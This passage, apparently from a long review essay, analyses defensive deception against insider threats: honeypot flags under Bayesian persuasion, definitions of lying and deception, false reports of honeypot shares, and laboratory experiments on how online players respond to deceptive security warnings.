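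where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is some belief that gives ω no probability at all. In other words, the receiver's belief is a mixture of the better belief he could have had and a completely wrong one. With two states, this means that another message would have led him to give the truth a higher probability.

When the insider sees a flag on a real server, he assigns a probability of 0.5 to the server being real, whereas without the flag he would have assigned 1. The flag is therefore deceptive there, with p equal to 0.5, even though he has applied Bayes' rule correctly. On a honeypot the same flag is not deceptive, because his belief would have been less accurate without it.

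Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false, regardless of the sender's intentions. Under this definition, lying and deception can each occur without the other. If the defender changed the wording from "honeypot" to "this may be a honeypot", her flags would no longer be lies, but they would deceive the insider just as much, because his beliefs and actions would be the same. If she swapped every label on the network and he knew it, the labels would all be lies but would not deceive him.

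Deception is also distinct from harm. The insider loses 30 because false flags deter visits he would have enjoyed, but he avoids losing 30 to honeypots because of the true flags, so on average he is no worse off than he would be with no flags. In a later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2024) gives several definitions of deception and, for each, identifies preferences for which behaviour is deceptive exactly when it does harm.

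The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* discusses whether a signal stops being deceptive once everyone takes its possible misuse into account. In its example, a firefly approaches an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. Mates flash, and predators have learned to copy them. A firefly that knows this raises its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3 when it sees a flash, so a predator's flash moves the firefly's belief towards the truth. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, whom the essay quotes, accept that the signal is then not deceptive. The essay puts less weight on the word, but argues that the predator is still exploiting a signal that gets its meaning from mates using it to find each other. A reader's comment adds that the flash also doubles the firefly's probability of a mate, which is what draws it in.

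Even if the argument that fireflies do not deceive is right, it does not apply to the defender. Every predator flashes, but the defender flags only three-sevenths of her real servers, so a flag on a real server moves the insider's belief away from the truth even after he has allowed for the rule. Such a flag meets the essay's first test for deception, which is that the receiver's belief gets worse and the sender gains.

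The next table applies these definitions to the false flag, silence about which nodes are decoys, and a false report of the number of decoys.

| Definition | False flag, published rule | Silence | False honeypot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional lie | Doubtful, since he is not meant to take it literally | No, unless silence has an agreed meaning | Yes |
| Traditional deception | Doubtful, unless he ends up nearly certain | No, if he knows there are decoys | Yes |
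| Preventing a true belief | Yes | Yes, if hiding the decoys counts | Yes |
| Sobel | Yes | Only if he would have believed the truth | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the practice in the last column. That seems the right place for a company to draw its main line, because the other two practices still work when staff know about them.

### What security researchers call deception

In their survey of defensive deception, Pawlick and colleagues count preventing a true belief as deception. They choose this definition, which the encyclopedia presents and then questions, because it covers the variety of techniques in use. As a result, "deception" in security papers often means little more than concealment.

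Within that broad category, they distinguish *mimesis*, which creates a specific false belief, from *crypsis*, which hides something true. They divide crypsis into four types, by whether the defender alters the hidden thing or uses other things to conceal it, and by whether she does so with information or with movement. They divide mimesis into two types, by whether it is a single encounter or a longer interaction, which makes six types in total.

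| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters the hidden data | Adding noise to personal records |
| Moving target defence | Changes the hidden system over time or at random | Reconfiguring a network |
| Obfuscation | Hides real information among false | Sending decoy traffic |
| Mixing | Hides one user among others by exchange | Cars swapping pseudonyms at junctions |
| Honey-x | Presents a false target once | A honeypot |
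| Attacker engagement | Misleads an intruder over many steps | Watching him inside the network before ejecting him |

The taxonomy helps a modeller choose a game, but not judge whether a technique is honest. Adding noise to personal records doesn't mislead anyone who has read the privacy notice. The taxonomy classifies a honeypot the same way whether it creates a false belief in someone who has never heard of honeypots or only uncertainty in an employee who knows that a third of the servers are decoys.

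### Reporting a false share of honeypots

In the duplicity game, a defender can give insiders a false prior, for example by announcing more honeypots than she runs. Huang and Zhu call this manipulation covert, and it is the one practice that is deception under every definition.

Suppose the 100-node network has only 9 honeypots but the defender reports 30. She follows the announced rule, flagging every honeypot and three-sevenths of the 91 real servers, so 39 of the 48 flags are false. The insider still calculates a posterior probability of 0.5 that a flagged node is a honeypot and 0 that an unflagged node is, so he avoids all 48 flagged nodes. If he had known the true share of honeypots, she could have kept him out of at most 18 nodes.

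The insider's average posterior is now 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, which matches neither the true share of 0.09 nor the reported 0.30. Huang and Zhu prove that Bayes plausibility holds for every message rule only if the insider's prior is the true one. Persuasion seemed innocent because his beliefs were right on average, and they no longer are.

In the case study, only self-interested insiders enter if everyone believes that between 47.4 and 76.9 per cent of nodes are honeypots. If there are in fact none, the defender gains 1 from each of those visits and loses nothing to malicious insiders, who stay out. With 32 per cent of insiders self-interested, her payoff is 0.32 per node, compared with at most 0.123 when the believed share is the true one.

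Messages help the defender when the reported share of honeypots falls outside that range. If insiders believe that 90 per cent of nodes are honeypots, they all stay out. But she can make every server return the same error message and announce that all real servers and 30 per cent of honeypots return it. She has no honeypots, so nobody can catch her breaking the rule for them. Insiders who see the message then put the probability that the server is a honeypot at 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73, and her payoff is 0.32 again.

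Huang and Zhu state that the defender does best when she has no honeypots but reports a high share of them. This is true only if self-interested insiders make up more than about 43 per cent of all insiders. At their figure of 32 per cent, she does better with the opposite lie, making every node a honeypot while insiders believe that few are. All the insiders would then enter and her payoff would be 0.584, though she would have no real servers left to protect.

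They also report that, when the reported shares are false, the best message rule raises the defender's payoff by 59.3 per cent on average. This figure compares the best messages with no messages, over all combinations of true and reported shares, so it does not measure what the lie adds. Recalculating from the payoff table gives an increase of about 84 per cent, from 0.102 to 0.188 per node, so the published figure may rest on a different mix of motives. A better baseline for measuring the lie is the payoff from the best messages with an honest report, which averages −0.008 per node over the same true shares. The lie therefore adds about 0.196 per node, slightly more than the entire payoff of 0.188.

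### How long the false belief lasts

In the duplicity game, the defender does at least as well with a bigger lie as with a smaller one, provided she uses the best messages. This is plausible only because each insider acts once and learns nothing.

In the case study, self-interested insiders would soon test a false report by visiting nodes. Suppose the defender reports 60 per cent honeypots but runs none, and staff think there is a 90 per cent chance that the report is true and a 10 per cent chance that there are no honeypots. They initially assign a probability of 0.54 to any given node being a honeypot. After one visit to a node that turns out to be real, this falls to 0.47, just below the malicious insider's threshold. If they were 99 per cent sure of the report, four such visits would bring the probability below the threshold. The malicious insider can avoid the risk of visiting nodes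 himself by asking a colleague.

On the 100-node network, a lie could go undetected for much longer. An insider who obeys the flags enters only unflagged nodes and finds that they are all real, as the rule predicts. His one clue is that he sees 48 flags instead of the 60 he expects. The defender could remove that clue by breaking her rule and flagging 12 more real servers. The insider could not then discover that he had been misled while he obeyed the flags, but someone who ignored them would find real servers at 51 of the 60 flagged nodes.

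*Dynamic Deception* (2016) models an informed player who acts repeatedly while an uninformed player sees her actions only through noise. The informed player's behaviour depends on the interest rate times the variance of the noise, divided by a limit on her resources. When this ratio is large, she exploits her knowledge as freely as she would in a single encounter. The model is not about insiders, but it suggests that a defender can worry less about visitors learning from experience when they cannot easily tell a honeypot from a real server. But staff in the example above needed to know that the node they had entered was real.

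### Honest disagreement and partial knowledge

People can start from different priors without anyone having lied. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016), Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara study a sender and a receiver who openly disagree. They give conditions under which the sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even where she would gain nothing if they shared a prior.

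An example is the defender who wants to catch the insider in honeypots and who could gain nothing from messages. She knows that 30 of the 100 nodes are honeypots, and she loses 40 if she sends no messages. Suppose the insider thinks the share is 40 per cent. If she flags all 30 honeypots and 46 of the 70 real servers, his posterior probability that a flagged node is a honeypot is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 46/70), or just over 0.5. He stays out of the flagged nodes and enters the other 24, which are all real servers, so she loses 24 instead of 40.

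The arithmetic would be the same if the defender had planted the 40 per cent figure herself, but here she did not cause the attacker's mistake. The widest definitions in the encyclopedia would still count leaving it uncorrected as deception by omission. "Disagreement" is also too mild a word here, since she set the number of honeypots and he is wrong about it. It fits better where neither side has the facts, such as the chance that a new audit team will cope with its workload.

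An insider may also know a true fact that is too general to protect him from deception. Ettinger and Jehiel, in *A Theory of Deception*, model people who know only roughly how their opponent behaves and adopt the simplest theory that fits. Suppose a company announces, truthfully, that a third of its warnings lead to an audit. Audits follow 40 of the 60 warnings in finance and none of the 60 in marketing. An employee in marketing who applies the company-wide figure will obey warnings that nobody intends to follow up. If the company published only the average to get him to do so, it would be misleading him with a true statement.

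### Deception that arises because it pays

In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) use "purposeful deception" to mean misleading behaviour that appears in equilibrium because it improves the defender's result. They contrast it with methods that maximise an opponent's confusion for its own sake, which can waste resources.

In one example, an attacker crosses a four-by-four grid towards one of two sites. Only the defender knows which site is the true asset, though both sides start from a prior probability of 0.2 for site 0 and 0.8 for site 1. At each step the defender sends resources to one site, and the attacker sees which. She gains 1 for each step spent on the true asset before he reaches either site, and loses 25 if he reaches the true asset.

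The defender starts at site 0 with probability 0.71 if it is the true asset and 0.16 if site 1 is. An attacker who sees her start at site 0 raises his probability that it is the true asset from 0.2 to 0.142/0.270, or about 0.53. She then keeps sending resources to site 0 whichever asset is true, so he learns nothing more. When he reaches the point where the routes to the two sites divide, his belief is exactly the one at which he is indifferent between them.

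Her expected payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the true asset were public. This 19 per cent improvement is the total value of her private knowledge, including what she gains by merely keeping it secret.

The defender makes no false report, and the attacker's beliefs are correct on average. Because their interests are exactly opposed, she could publish her probabilities and still expect at least −16.68. But when site 1 is the true asset and she starts at site 0, the probability he assigns to the truth falls from 0.8 to 0.47, whereas starting at site 1 would have raised it to 0.92. This is deception by Sobel's definition. A player in equilibrium has therefore allowed for deception, but may still be deceived.

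### Deceiving one's own staff

An outside attacker has little claim to the truth about a company's defences, but an insider may be a loyal colleague, and the defender cannot tell in advance whether they are.

The case for announcing a false honeypot share is stronger than it looks, because most people who walk into honeypots are not thieves, and replacing real honeypots with imaginary ones can spare honest staff. In the case study, under the best truthfully announced share, a self-interested employee expects to gain 0.384 per node because he keeps running into decoys. If the decoys exist only in the announcement, he gains 1 per node. A malicious insider gains nothing either way.

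But that benefit depends on the case study's assumption that 68 per cent of the insiders are malicious, which is probably far too high. If 5 per cent were malicious, the best honest policy would be to run no honeypots and say so, for a payoff of 0.905 per node. The lie would raise the payoff by 0.045, to 0.95, but the company would be deceiving 19 honest people for every thief. The gain would be larger if thefts did more damage than in the payoff table.

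The defender also has to consider what happens if staff find out. With the original mix of motives, everyone would then enter every node and her payoff would drop to −0.292. The lie beats the best honest share only if staff believe it more than about two-thirds of the time. This threshold leaves out the damage to later messages. An employee who has caught the security team inventing honeypots has good reason to doubt even its true audit warnings. Huang and Zhu call the tool a "trust manipulator", but trust in their model is just the insider's prior, which does not fall when the defender uses it.

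Employees' resentment may matter as much as their disbelief. Joshi and colleagues warn that employees who feel distrusted look for ways round the official process. Their warning is about monitoring in general, but it seems likely to apply more strongly to monitoring that relies on lies. The security team may also have reservations about lying. Pawlick and colleagues cite experiments in which people pass up money more often when earning it requires a lie than when it requires only a choice.

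A published rule avoids most of these problems because staff have nothing hidden to discover. It still leaves some honest people worse off on particular days. For example, a warning might lead a nurse to give up on a record she needed, when opening it would not have triggered an audit. She could reasonably object to the rule, but she can also read it, argue against it and ask for an exception, which she cannot do with a false number she has no reason to question.

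## Whether people respond to warnings as Bayesian reasoners

A published rule protects servers only if the people who read it act on it. The insiders in the examples so far update by Bayes' rule, take the action with the highest expected payoff, and do what the defender prefers when two actions are equally good. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested these assumptions together in an online game about insider theft, and most players continued with the theft after a warning.

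### The Insider Attack Game

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the game. The player takes the role of an employee who wants to steal data from one of six computers, while two security analysts monitor one computer each. Each computer displays the points the player gains if it is unmonitored, the points the player loses if it is monitored, and the probability that it is monitored. The player picks a computer, may then see a warning that an analyst is monitoring it, and either continues or withdraws for zero points. After five practice trials, the player completes four rounds of 25 trials, with new computers in each round.

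The warnings follow the rule from the air-marshal paper, so an attack after a warning is worth zero on average. One computer in the first round has a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a monitoring probability of 36 per cent. Over 100 visits, it shows 36 true warnings and 36 false ones. On the other 28 visits there is no warning and an attack is certain to succeed, so a player who attacks only on those visits gains 140 points, or 1.4 per visit averaged over all 100.

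Cranford and colleagues recruited American players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid each player $1 plus a bonus of 2 cents a point, capped at $4.50. One group saw no warnings, and a second saw the warnings just described. A third group was also told, in each warning, how often that computer's warnings were false.

### Attacks after a warning

The predictions in the table assume that a rational player withdraws at every warning and attacks otherwise.

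| Messages | Players | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True warnings only | None | 67% | – |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| True and false warnings, false share stated | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Warnings reduced the attack rate by 19 percentage points, whereas the theory predicted a reduction of 67 points. Players who saw a warning attacked about 72 per cent of the time. The rate was almost the same for true and false warnings, because nothing on the screen distinguished them. Nearly half of the players attacked on more than 95 per cent of trials.

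No human participants played a version with only true warnings. Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues had simulated one before the experiments in *Learning about Cyber Deception through Simulations* (2018), and their simulated attackers mostly settled at an attack rate between 60 and 65 per cent. That is lower than the 79 per cent observed with false warnings, but it would not be better for the defender, because true warnings stop only the attacks that an analyst would have caught. About 67 attempts in 100 would still succeed. With false warnings, players attacked unmonitored computers about 80 per cent of the time, so roughly 53 attempts in 100 succeeded. The false warnings therefore protected some computers, but far fewer than the theory predicted.

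### A prediction that depends on ties

An attack after a warning is worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing, so a rational player could attack after every warning or after none and expect to earn the same. Any attack rate from 33 to 100 per cent is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule and payoff maximisation. The 33 per cent prediction depends on assuming, by convention, that an indifferent insider does what the defender prefers. As this implies, Cranford and colleagues found no difference in total points between the three groups.

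The third group provides better evidence about belief updating because its players did not need to apply Bayes' rule. The percentage in each warning was already the posterior probability that no analyst was there. These players still attacked about as often as the second group, so difficulty with Bayes' rule is unlikely to be the main reason players ignored the warnings.

A model called *quantal response* explains much of the gap between prediction and behaviour. It replaces the sharp belief threshold with a curve, so that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In a common version, if attacking is worth V more than withdrawing, a player attacks with probability

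1 / (1 + e^(−βV)),

where β measures his sensitivity to payoffs. When V is zero he attacks half the time, whatever β is. In the group without warnings, V averaged about 1.4 and players attacked 98.4 per cent of the time, which implies a β of about 2.9. The same curve predicts that players in the other groups attack almost always when they see no warning and half the time when they see one, or about 67 per cent overall. This accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap between 33 and 79 per cent.

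A player on this curve would have to value the attack at about 0.3 points, less than one cent, to attack 72 per cent of the time after a warning. A single curve does not distinguish people who obeyed from people who always attacked, but it shows that a slight preference for attacking can defeat a rule that leaves insiders indifferent.

Players also had a reason to gamble early in the game, because a negative total did not reduce their pay. In *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) gave about half of their 396 players 100 points at the start instead of a fixed payment of $1, so that early losses would cost them money. Among players who could see the monitoring probabilities, this reduced attacks in the first two rounds but not in the last two.

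Half of the players in the same experiment could not see the monitoring probabilities. These players attacked less often because they saw more warnings, not because they were more careful. They saw more warnings because they chose computers with high rewards and low penalties, which analysts monitored more often.

### Learning from remembered outcomes

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' behaviour with *instance-based learning*, a theory in which people recall how similar decisions turned out instead of calculating odds. Their computer model of a player works as follows:

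- It stores each decision as an "instance", made up of the situation, the action and the outcome.
- When it faces a new decision, it gives each stored instance i an activation Aᵢ = ln Σ tⱼ^(−0.5) + Sᵢ + noise. Here tⱼ is the time since the instance's j-th occurrence, and Sᵢ is zero for a perfect match with the current situation and negative otherwise. Recent, frequent and similar experiences therefore have the highest activation.
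- It converts the activations into weights, Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ) / Σ e^(Aⱼ), which sum to 1.
- It averages the remembered outcomes Vᵢ using these weights. The result, Σ PᵢVᵢ, is the "blended" value of attacking.
- It attacks if the blended value is above zero.

The model uses blended values twice in each trial, first to choose the computer with the highest value and then to decide whether to continue the attack. For the second decision, the only feature it uses is whether a warning has appeared, because the pop-up message covers the computer's details on the screen.

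Suppose a player has twice attacked after a warning, winning 5 points four trials ago and losing 5 points one trial ago. Without noise, the two memories have weights in the ratio 4^(−0.5) to 1^(−0.5), or 1 to 2. The blended value of attacking is (5 − 2 × 5)/3, or about −1.7, so he withdraws.

The model also stores what the player expected before he saw the result. Before his loss, his only memory was the win, so he expected to gain 5. That expectation is as recent as the loss and has the same weight. The blended value is now (5 − 2 × 5 + 2 × 5)/5 = 1, so he attacks again. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias, since an optimistic guess later counts as evidence. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack rate of about 49 per cent for a version of the model without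 stored expectations and about 79 per cent with them.

The full model fits the second group well. Its predicted attack rate on each trial typically differs from the players' by about 4 percentage points, and the correlation between the two is 0.72. It also reproduces the range of behaviour, from people who usually obey to people who always attack. For the third group, a version that used the stated percentages of false warnings predicted too few attacks. A version without them was more accurate, which suggests that players ignored the percentages.

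However, the researchers revised the model after seeing how people played. The 2018 version had predicted in advance an attack rate just below 50 per cent. The revised model's good fit therefore shows only that memory could explain the behaviour. Players who simply found withdrawing dull might attack about as often on average.

### Showing fewer warnings

If people ignore warnings because they see too many, a defender might do better by sending fewer. Cooney and colleagues tested this with the same game. They left some monitored computers without a warning but kept the ratio of true to false warnings the same, so an attack after a warning was still worth zero on average. They had proved that this makes the defender worse off against a perfectly rational attacker.

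With real people, showing fewer warnings helps the defender only if a large enough share of those warned withdraw. In the 2021 experiment, players saw a warning in about two-thirds of trials and 28 per cent of warned players withdrew, so warnings stopped about 19 attempts in 100. If the defender showed a quarter fewer warnings, more than 37 per cent of warned players would have to withdraw for her to stop more attempts than before.

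Cooney and colleagues tried three schemes for showing fewer warnings. One cut warnings by a quarter on every computer. The other two set the reduction separately for each computer, using a decision tree and a neural network trained on 17,786 decisions by players who had seen a warning. These two cut warnings by up to about half on risky computers with high rewards and hardly at all on less tempting ones.

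All three schemes left the defender better off than the rule designed for rational attackers, and the neural network did best. But the two learned models predicted individual choices poorly. Their reported precision and recall imply that they did little or no better than guessing "attack" every time. The advantage over a uniform cut presumably came from broad differences between computers.

Players who saw no warning attacked more than 96 per cent of the time under every scheme, even though an analyst might have been monitoring the computer, so each warning the defender left out made her worse off. Cooney and colleagues also tested a scheme that adjusted only the share of false warnings. It warned more often, to reduce the losses on computers without a warning, but did worse than the original rule. In their paper on personalised warnings, Cranford and colleagues, several of whom had worked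 on these schemes, judged that such algorithms did not improve substantially on the original.

### Adapting warnings to each player

A defender could also try to regain the trust of a player who has stopped believing the warnings. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford and colleagues divided the game into blocks of ten trials. Some blocks had only true warnings, so that players who ignored them would lose points, and the others used the original mixture of true and false warnings. An algorithm used each player's record to estimate whether another truthful block would be worthwhile.

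The 99 players attacked less often than the earlier group, but the defender was only marginally better off, because truthful blocks left every unmonitored computer without a warning. The comparison is imperfect because a point was worth 1 cent in this experiment and 2 cents in the earlier one.

About 44 per cent of the players attacked on at least 95 per cent of trials. The algorithm responded by showing them almost nothing but true warnings, and they still attacked. Indifference cannot explain this, because on the computer with a reward and penalty of 5, a player who ignores true warnings expects 1.4 points per visit, while one who obeys them expects 3.2. In a survey afterwards, about a third of these players said they ignored the warnings or always attacked. Their persistent attacking is the clearest departure from rational play in these experiments, but it cost each player less than 2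 cents per visit.

The personalised scheme runs the memory model alongside each player, replacing the model's simulated experiences with the player's real ones. The model predicted 86 to 91 per cent of players' choices in each round, whereas always guessing "attack" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. If an analyst is monitoring the chosen computer, the scheme displays whichever message makes an attack more likely, so that the analyst can catch the player. Otherwise, it displays the message that makes an attack less likely.

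In simulations, this reduced attacks by an average of 2.7 per cent, but it could backfire badly against an insider who understood it. If the model predicts that he is more likely to attack when he sees no warning, the scheme shows a warning only when the computer is unmonitored, so he can infer from a warning that it is safe to attack. This scheme therefore depends on keeping its rule secret, unlike the flags on the 100-node network, which still worked when the insider knew the rule.

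### When warnings fail to appear

A real insider may overlook a warning or imagine one. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (Cranford, Ou and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for this case, called Confusion Signaling, which adjusts the number of false warnings so that the expected value of attacking is still zero when the insider notices a warning.

To imitate these errors, the researchers removed 30 per cent of the scheduled warnings and added a warning on 10 per cent of the occasions when none was scheduled. If a computer's reward and penalty were equal and analysts monitored it a third of the time, a player would then see a warning on 47 per cent of visits, compared with 67 per cent under the original rule.

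The 101 players attacked less often than the 2021 group. Far fewer of them attacked almost every time, and many attacked on about 60 per cent of trials. Players kept attacking computers without a warning and became more cautious when they saw one. The researchers had expected players to become wary of computers without a warning, because analysts now sometimes monitored those too. The researchers suggest that players dwelt on their unexpected losses and remembered them as if a warning had appeared. They added this process to their model afterwards, so the experiment does not test it.

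The instructions may have contributed to the surprise. They told players that a computer without a warning was never monitored, which was no longer true. In the duplicity game's terms, the manipulation was covert, and the result might not hold for players who knew the real rule. The value of a point also differed from the 2021 experiment. By the last two rounds, the defender's losses were about the same as under the original rule.

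### Persuasion experiments outside security

Economists have tested persuasion outside security scenarios. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) used a design in which a sender could sometimes secretly revise her message rule. They compared messages the receiver could verify with unverifiable ones.

The theory predicts that when a sender commits to a rule for sending messages, the receiver learns more if he cannot verify them, as on the 100-node network, and less if he can. A receiver who can verify messages learns everything without commitment, but a sender who commits can withhold some of the proof.

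Participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some responded more or less strongly than predicted. Some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness", communicating too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not. A defender who could commit to a rule might therefore use that power poorly, even if her staff were perfect Bayesians.

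*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) lists four other groups of laboratory experiments on persuasion and calls the evidence from outside the laboratory sparse. It also derives two conditions that a set of observed choices must meet to be consistent with persuasion, without assuming what the sender wants. Checking for these conditions could be useful in a company, where researchers rarely know exactly what a security team is trying to achieve.

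According to *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), people sometimes react too strongly to information and sometimes too weakly. The paper cites an experiment in which roughly linear updating described behaviour well. A linear updater moves only part of the way from his prior to the correct posterior. If the weight he puts on the correct posterior is λ, his belief is

(1 − λ) × prior + λ × correct posterior,

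and Bayes' rule is the case where λ is 1.

### Planning for imperfect receivers

On the 100-node network, each of the best rule's 60 flags raised the insider's belief about the flagged node from 0.3 to exactly his threshold of 0.5. If λ is 0.8, a flag raises his belief only to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46, which is below the threshold, so he enters every node. A defender who knows λ can restore most of the protection by flagging fewer real servers.

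| Weight on correct posterior (λ) | Nodes protected with the original 60 flags | Nodes protected with the best rule for that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row even an honest label fails, because a label that would make a Bayesian certain that a node is a honeypot would raise his belief only to 0.475. A second honest label on the same honeypot would raise his belief by a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, to about 0.61, and he would stay out. A Bayesian would learn nothing from the second label. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves more generally that a sender can gain from a series of messages when the receiver updates too cautiously in this way.

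Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang developed the general theory for a single message. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) states their central condition, that the receiver's belief must be a fixed function of the correct posterior and the prior. The defender can then plot her payoff at each correct posterior, given the action the receiver will actually take there, and find the concave closure as before.

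The difficulty is that the sender has to know the function that describes how the receiver updates. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) restates a result that no way of updating is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. It concludes that a system designed around one fixed assumption about updating is not guaranteed to do well with people who update differently. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022) requires less knowledge, assuming only that the receiver's belief is close to the correct posterior, however he arrived at it.

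People may also hold the right belief and then choose imperfectly, as in quantal response models. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) study such a receiver choosing between two actions. They find conditions under which a signalling rule of the same form as the best one for a rational receiver is still optimal or nearly so. They also study rules for a sender who does not know how sensitive the receiver is to payoffs.

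Under the quantal curve, a safety margin reduces successful attacks on the computer with a reward and penalty of 5. With 36 false warnings in 100 visits, a player with a β of 2.9 attacks after half of them. The player therefore succeeds 18 times after a false warning and on the 28 visits without a warning, for a total of 46. With only 28 false warnings, an attack after a warning is worth about −0.6, and the player attacks after about 14 per cent of warnings. The player then succeeds about 4 times after a false warning and on the 36 visits without a warning, for a total of about 40.

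Planning for approximate best response gives a similar number. Suppose the defender fears that players might choose any action within half a point of the best one. She then needs an attack after a warning to be worth −0.5 or less, so she can show at most 29 false warnings.

None of the security experiments tested this modest change, a steady reduction in false warnings that keeps every true one. Cooney and colleagues reduced true and false warnings together, and the adaptive scheme switched between the original mixture and no false warnings. Players who ignored even true warnings would presumably still ignore them, but the change might persuade those who were close to indifferent.

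### From online players to employees

The largest penalty in the game was 10 points, or 20 cents in the 2021 experiment, while an employee caught stealing data may lose their job. The instructions also told players to steal, and the players had no other work to do. Most employees never face a choice about whether to steal, and those who do may feel guilty or worry about what their colleagues think of them. These differences suggest that employees would obey warnings more often than the players did. But employees who see a pop-up warning every day during legitimate work may stop reading it.

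Players also make 100 decisions and usually learn each result at once, whereas a real insider may act only a few times and never find out whether anyone was monitoring him. Cranford and colleagues acknowledge this limit. However, their players attacked at a high rate from the first trial, so disappointment with false warnings during the main game cannot fully explain why they attacked so often.

Comparisons between groups of players are therefore more useful than the attack rates. Telling players what share of warnings were false made no detectable difference, which should worry a defender who expects staff to weigh such figures. Higher stakes would not solve the problem of ties, because the rule causes it, not the players.

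In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) used more experienced participants. In each of three experiments, 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days working on a simulated company network. These conditions are closer to a real attack, but the groups were small and skilled attackers are not typical employees. A hospital that already uses pop-up warnings could run a more direct test by choosing at random which suspicious accesses trigger one. It could then audit a sample of accesses with and without a warning and compare how many improper accesses went ahead.

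## What insiders must know about the rule and defenders about insiders

To respond to the 60 flags as the theory predicts, even an insider who reasons perfectly must know that half of them are false and believe that the defender will keep to that share. The defender must know the insider's payoffs and prior, and her sensors must detect the state correctly.

### Reasons to believe the rule

For staff to believe a flagging rule, someone independent has to be able to inspect what the security team does, whether the company publishes the rule or has a script apply it. Publishing is simplest, but a defender who would like to flag every server could still promise to flag only 60. A script that places the flags at random removes the temptation to add a flag at each server, provided staff trust that nobody edits the script.

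A published rule also binds only the messages it covers. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and disclose only the results that suit her. She loses some of the benefit of commitment if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests she can run, and if selective disclosure could still help her after her best public test. The flag rule does not meet the second condition, because the insider already avoids flagged nodes and is certain that unflagged ones are real, so no further evidence would keep him out of them. A rule that left him in some doubt about the nodes he enters would be more exposed to this loss, because a well-chosen incident report might persuade him to stay out.

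Staff might instead trust the defender because of her record. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) show that a patient sender who relies on her reputation alone can match the average payoff of commitment only if receivers can monitor her perfectly and her best rule is partitional. A partitional rule always sends the same message in the same state. The flag rule is not partitional, since it flags some real servers but not others.

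The defender would like to flag every real server. She will leave 40 of them unflagged only if each false flag reduces her future credibility. But the rule requires 30 false flags, so she loses credibility even when she does exactly what she promised.

*Persuasion for the long run*, the version published in 2024, shows that reputation can support Bayesian persuasion without these damaging punishments if the public record contains only coarse summary statistics instead of every past message and outcome. For example, an independent reviewer might report each quarter whether half of the flags were on honeypots, without saying which ones.

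Staff's own actions also affect what they can learn from the record. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models receivers who may give up the announced rule for a more suspicious reading of the messages. If the sender's preferred action reveals nothing about the state and the other action does, receivers never give up the sender's best rule. The flags seem to fit this case, because staff who stay out of flagged nodes do not discover which flags were false. In some other cases, the sender does better in the long run with full disclosure.

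Repeated contact can also weaken the defender's position. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that a receiver may refuse to cooperate for a while to force the sender to be more honest. On the 100-node network, the insider loses nothing by doing this, because his payoff is 40 whether he obeys the flags or ignores them, and honest labels would raise it to 70. The defender loses all 60 protected nodes while the insider holds out. The paper concludes that practical applications need an explicit commitment device, since repeated interaction does not provide one.

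### Keeping to the rule most of the time

A security team might follow its written rule at most nodes and override it at others, much like the senders in Frechette's laboratory design. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) credit this approach to Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin and to Min.

Let ρ again be the probability that a message follows the original rule. Suppose the insider knows ρ but not which labels the defender chose freely, and that the defender flags the node whenever she is free to choose. If ρ is 0.8, she can still protect 60 nodes by writing a stricter rule that flags all the honeypots but only 20 of the 70 real servers. Her free choices then bring the expected number of flagged real servers back up to 30.

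This works until ρ falls to 4/7, or about 57 per cent, when the written rule can no longer call for any false flags because the overrides alone produce 30. If ρ is any lower, more than half of the flags are false, the insider ignores them all, and the number of protected nodes drops from 60 to zero. A company could tolerate quite a lot of indiscipline, but it would get little warning before the scheme collapsed.

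### Changes that nobody can detect

Lin and Liu consider a different limit on the sender. Receivers see how often she sends each message but not how she assigns messages to states, so she can change the assignment as long as each message's frequency stays the same. A rule is *credible* if no such change would benefit her.

One of their examples has the same numbers as the 100-node network. A dealer has promised to pass all the good cars, which are 30 per cent of the stock, and enough bad ones to bring the pass rate to 60 per cent. But she would rather keep a good car than a bad one, so she fails all the good cars and passes only bad ones. The pass rate is still 60 per cent, but buyers who understand her incentives ignore whether a car passed.

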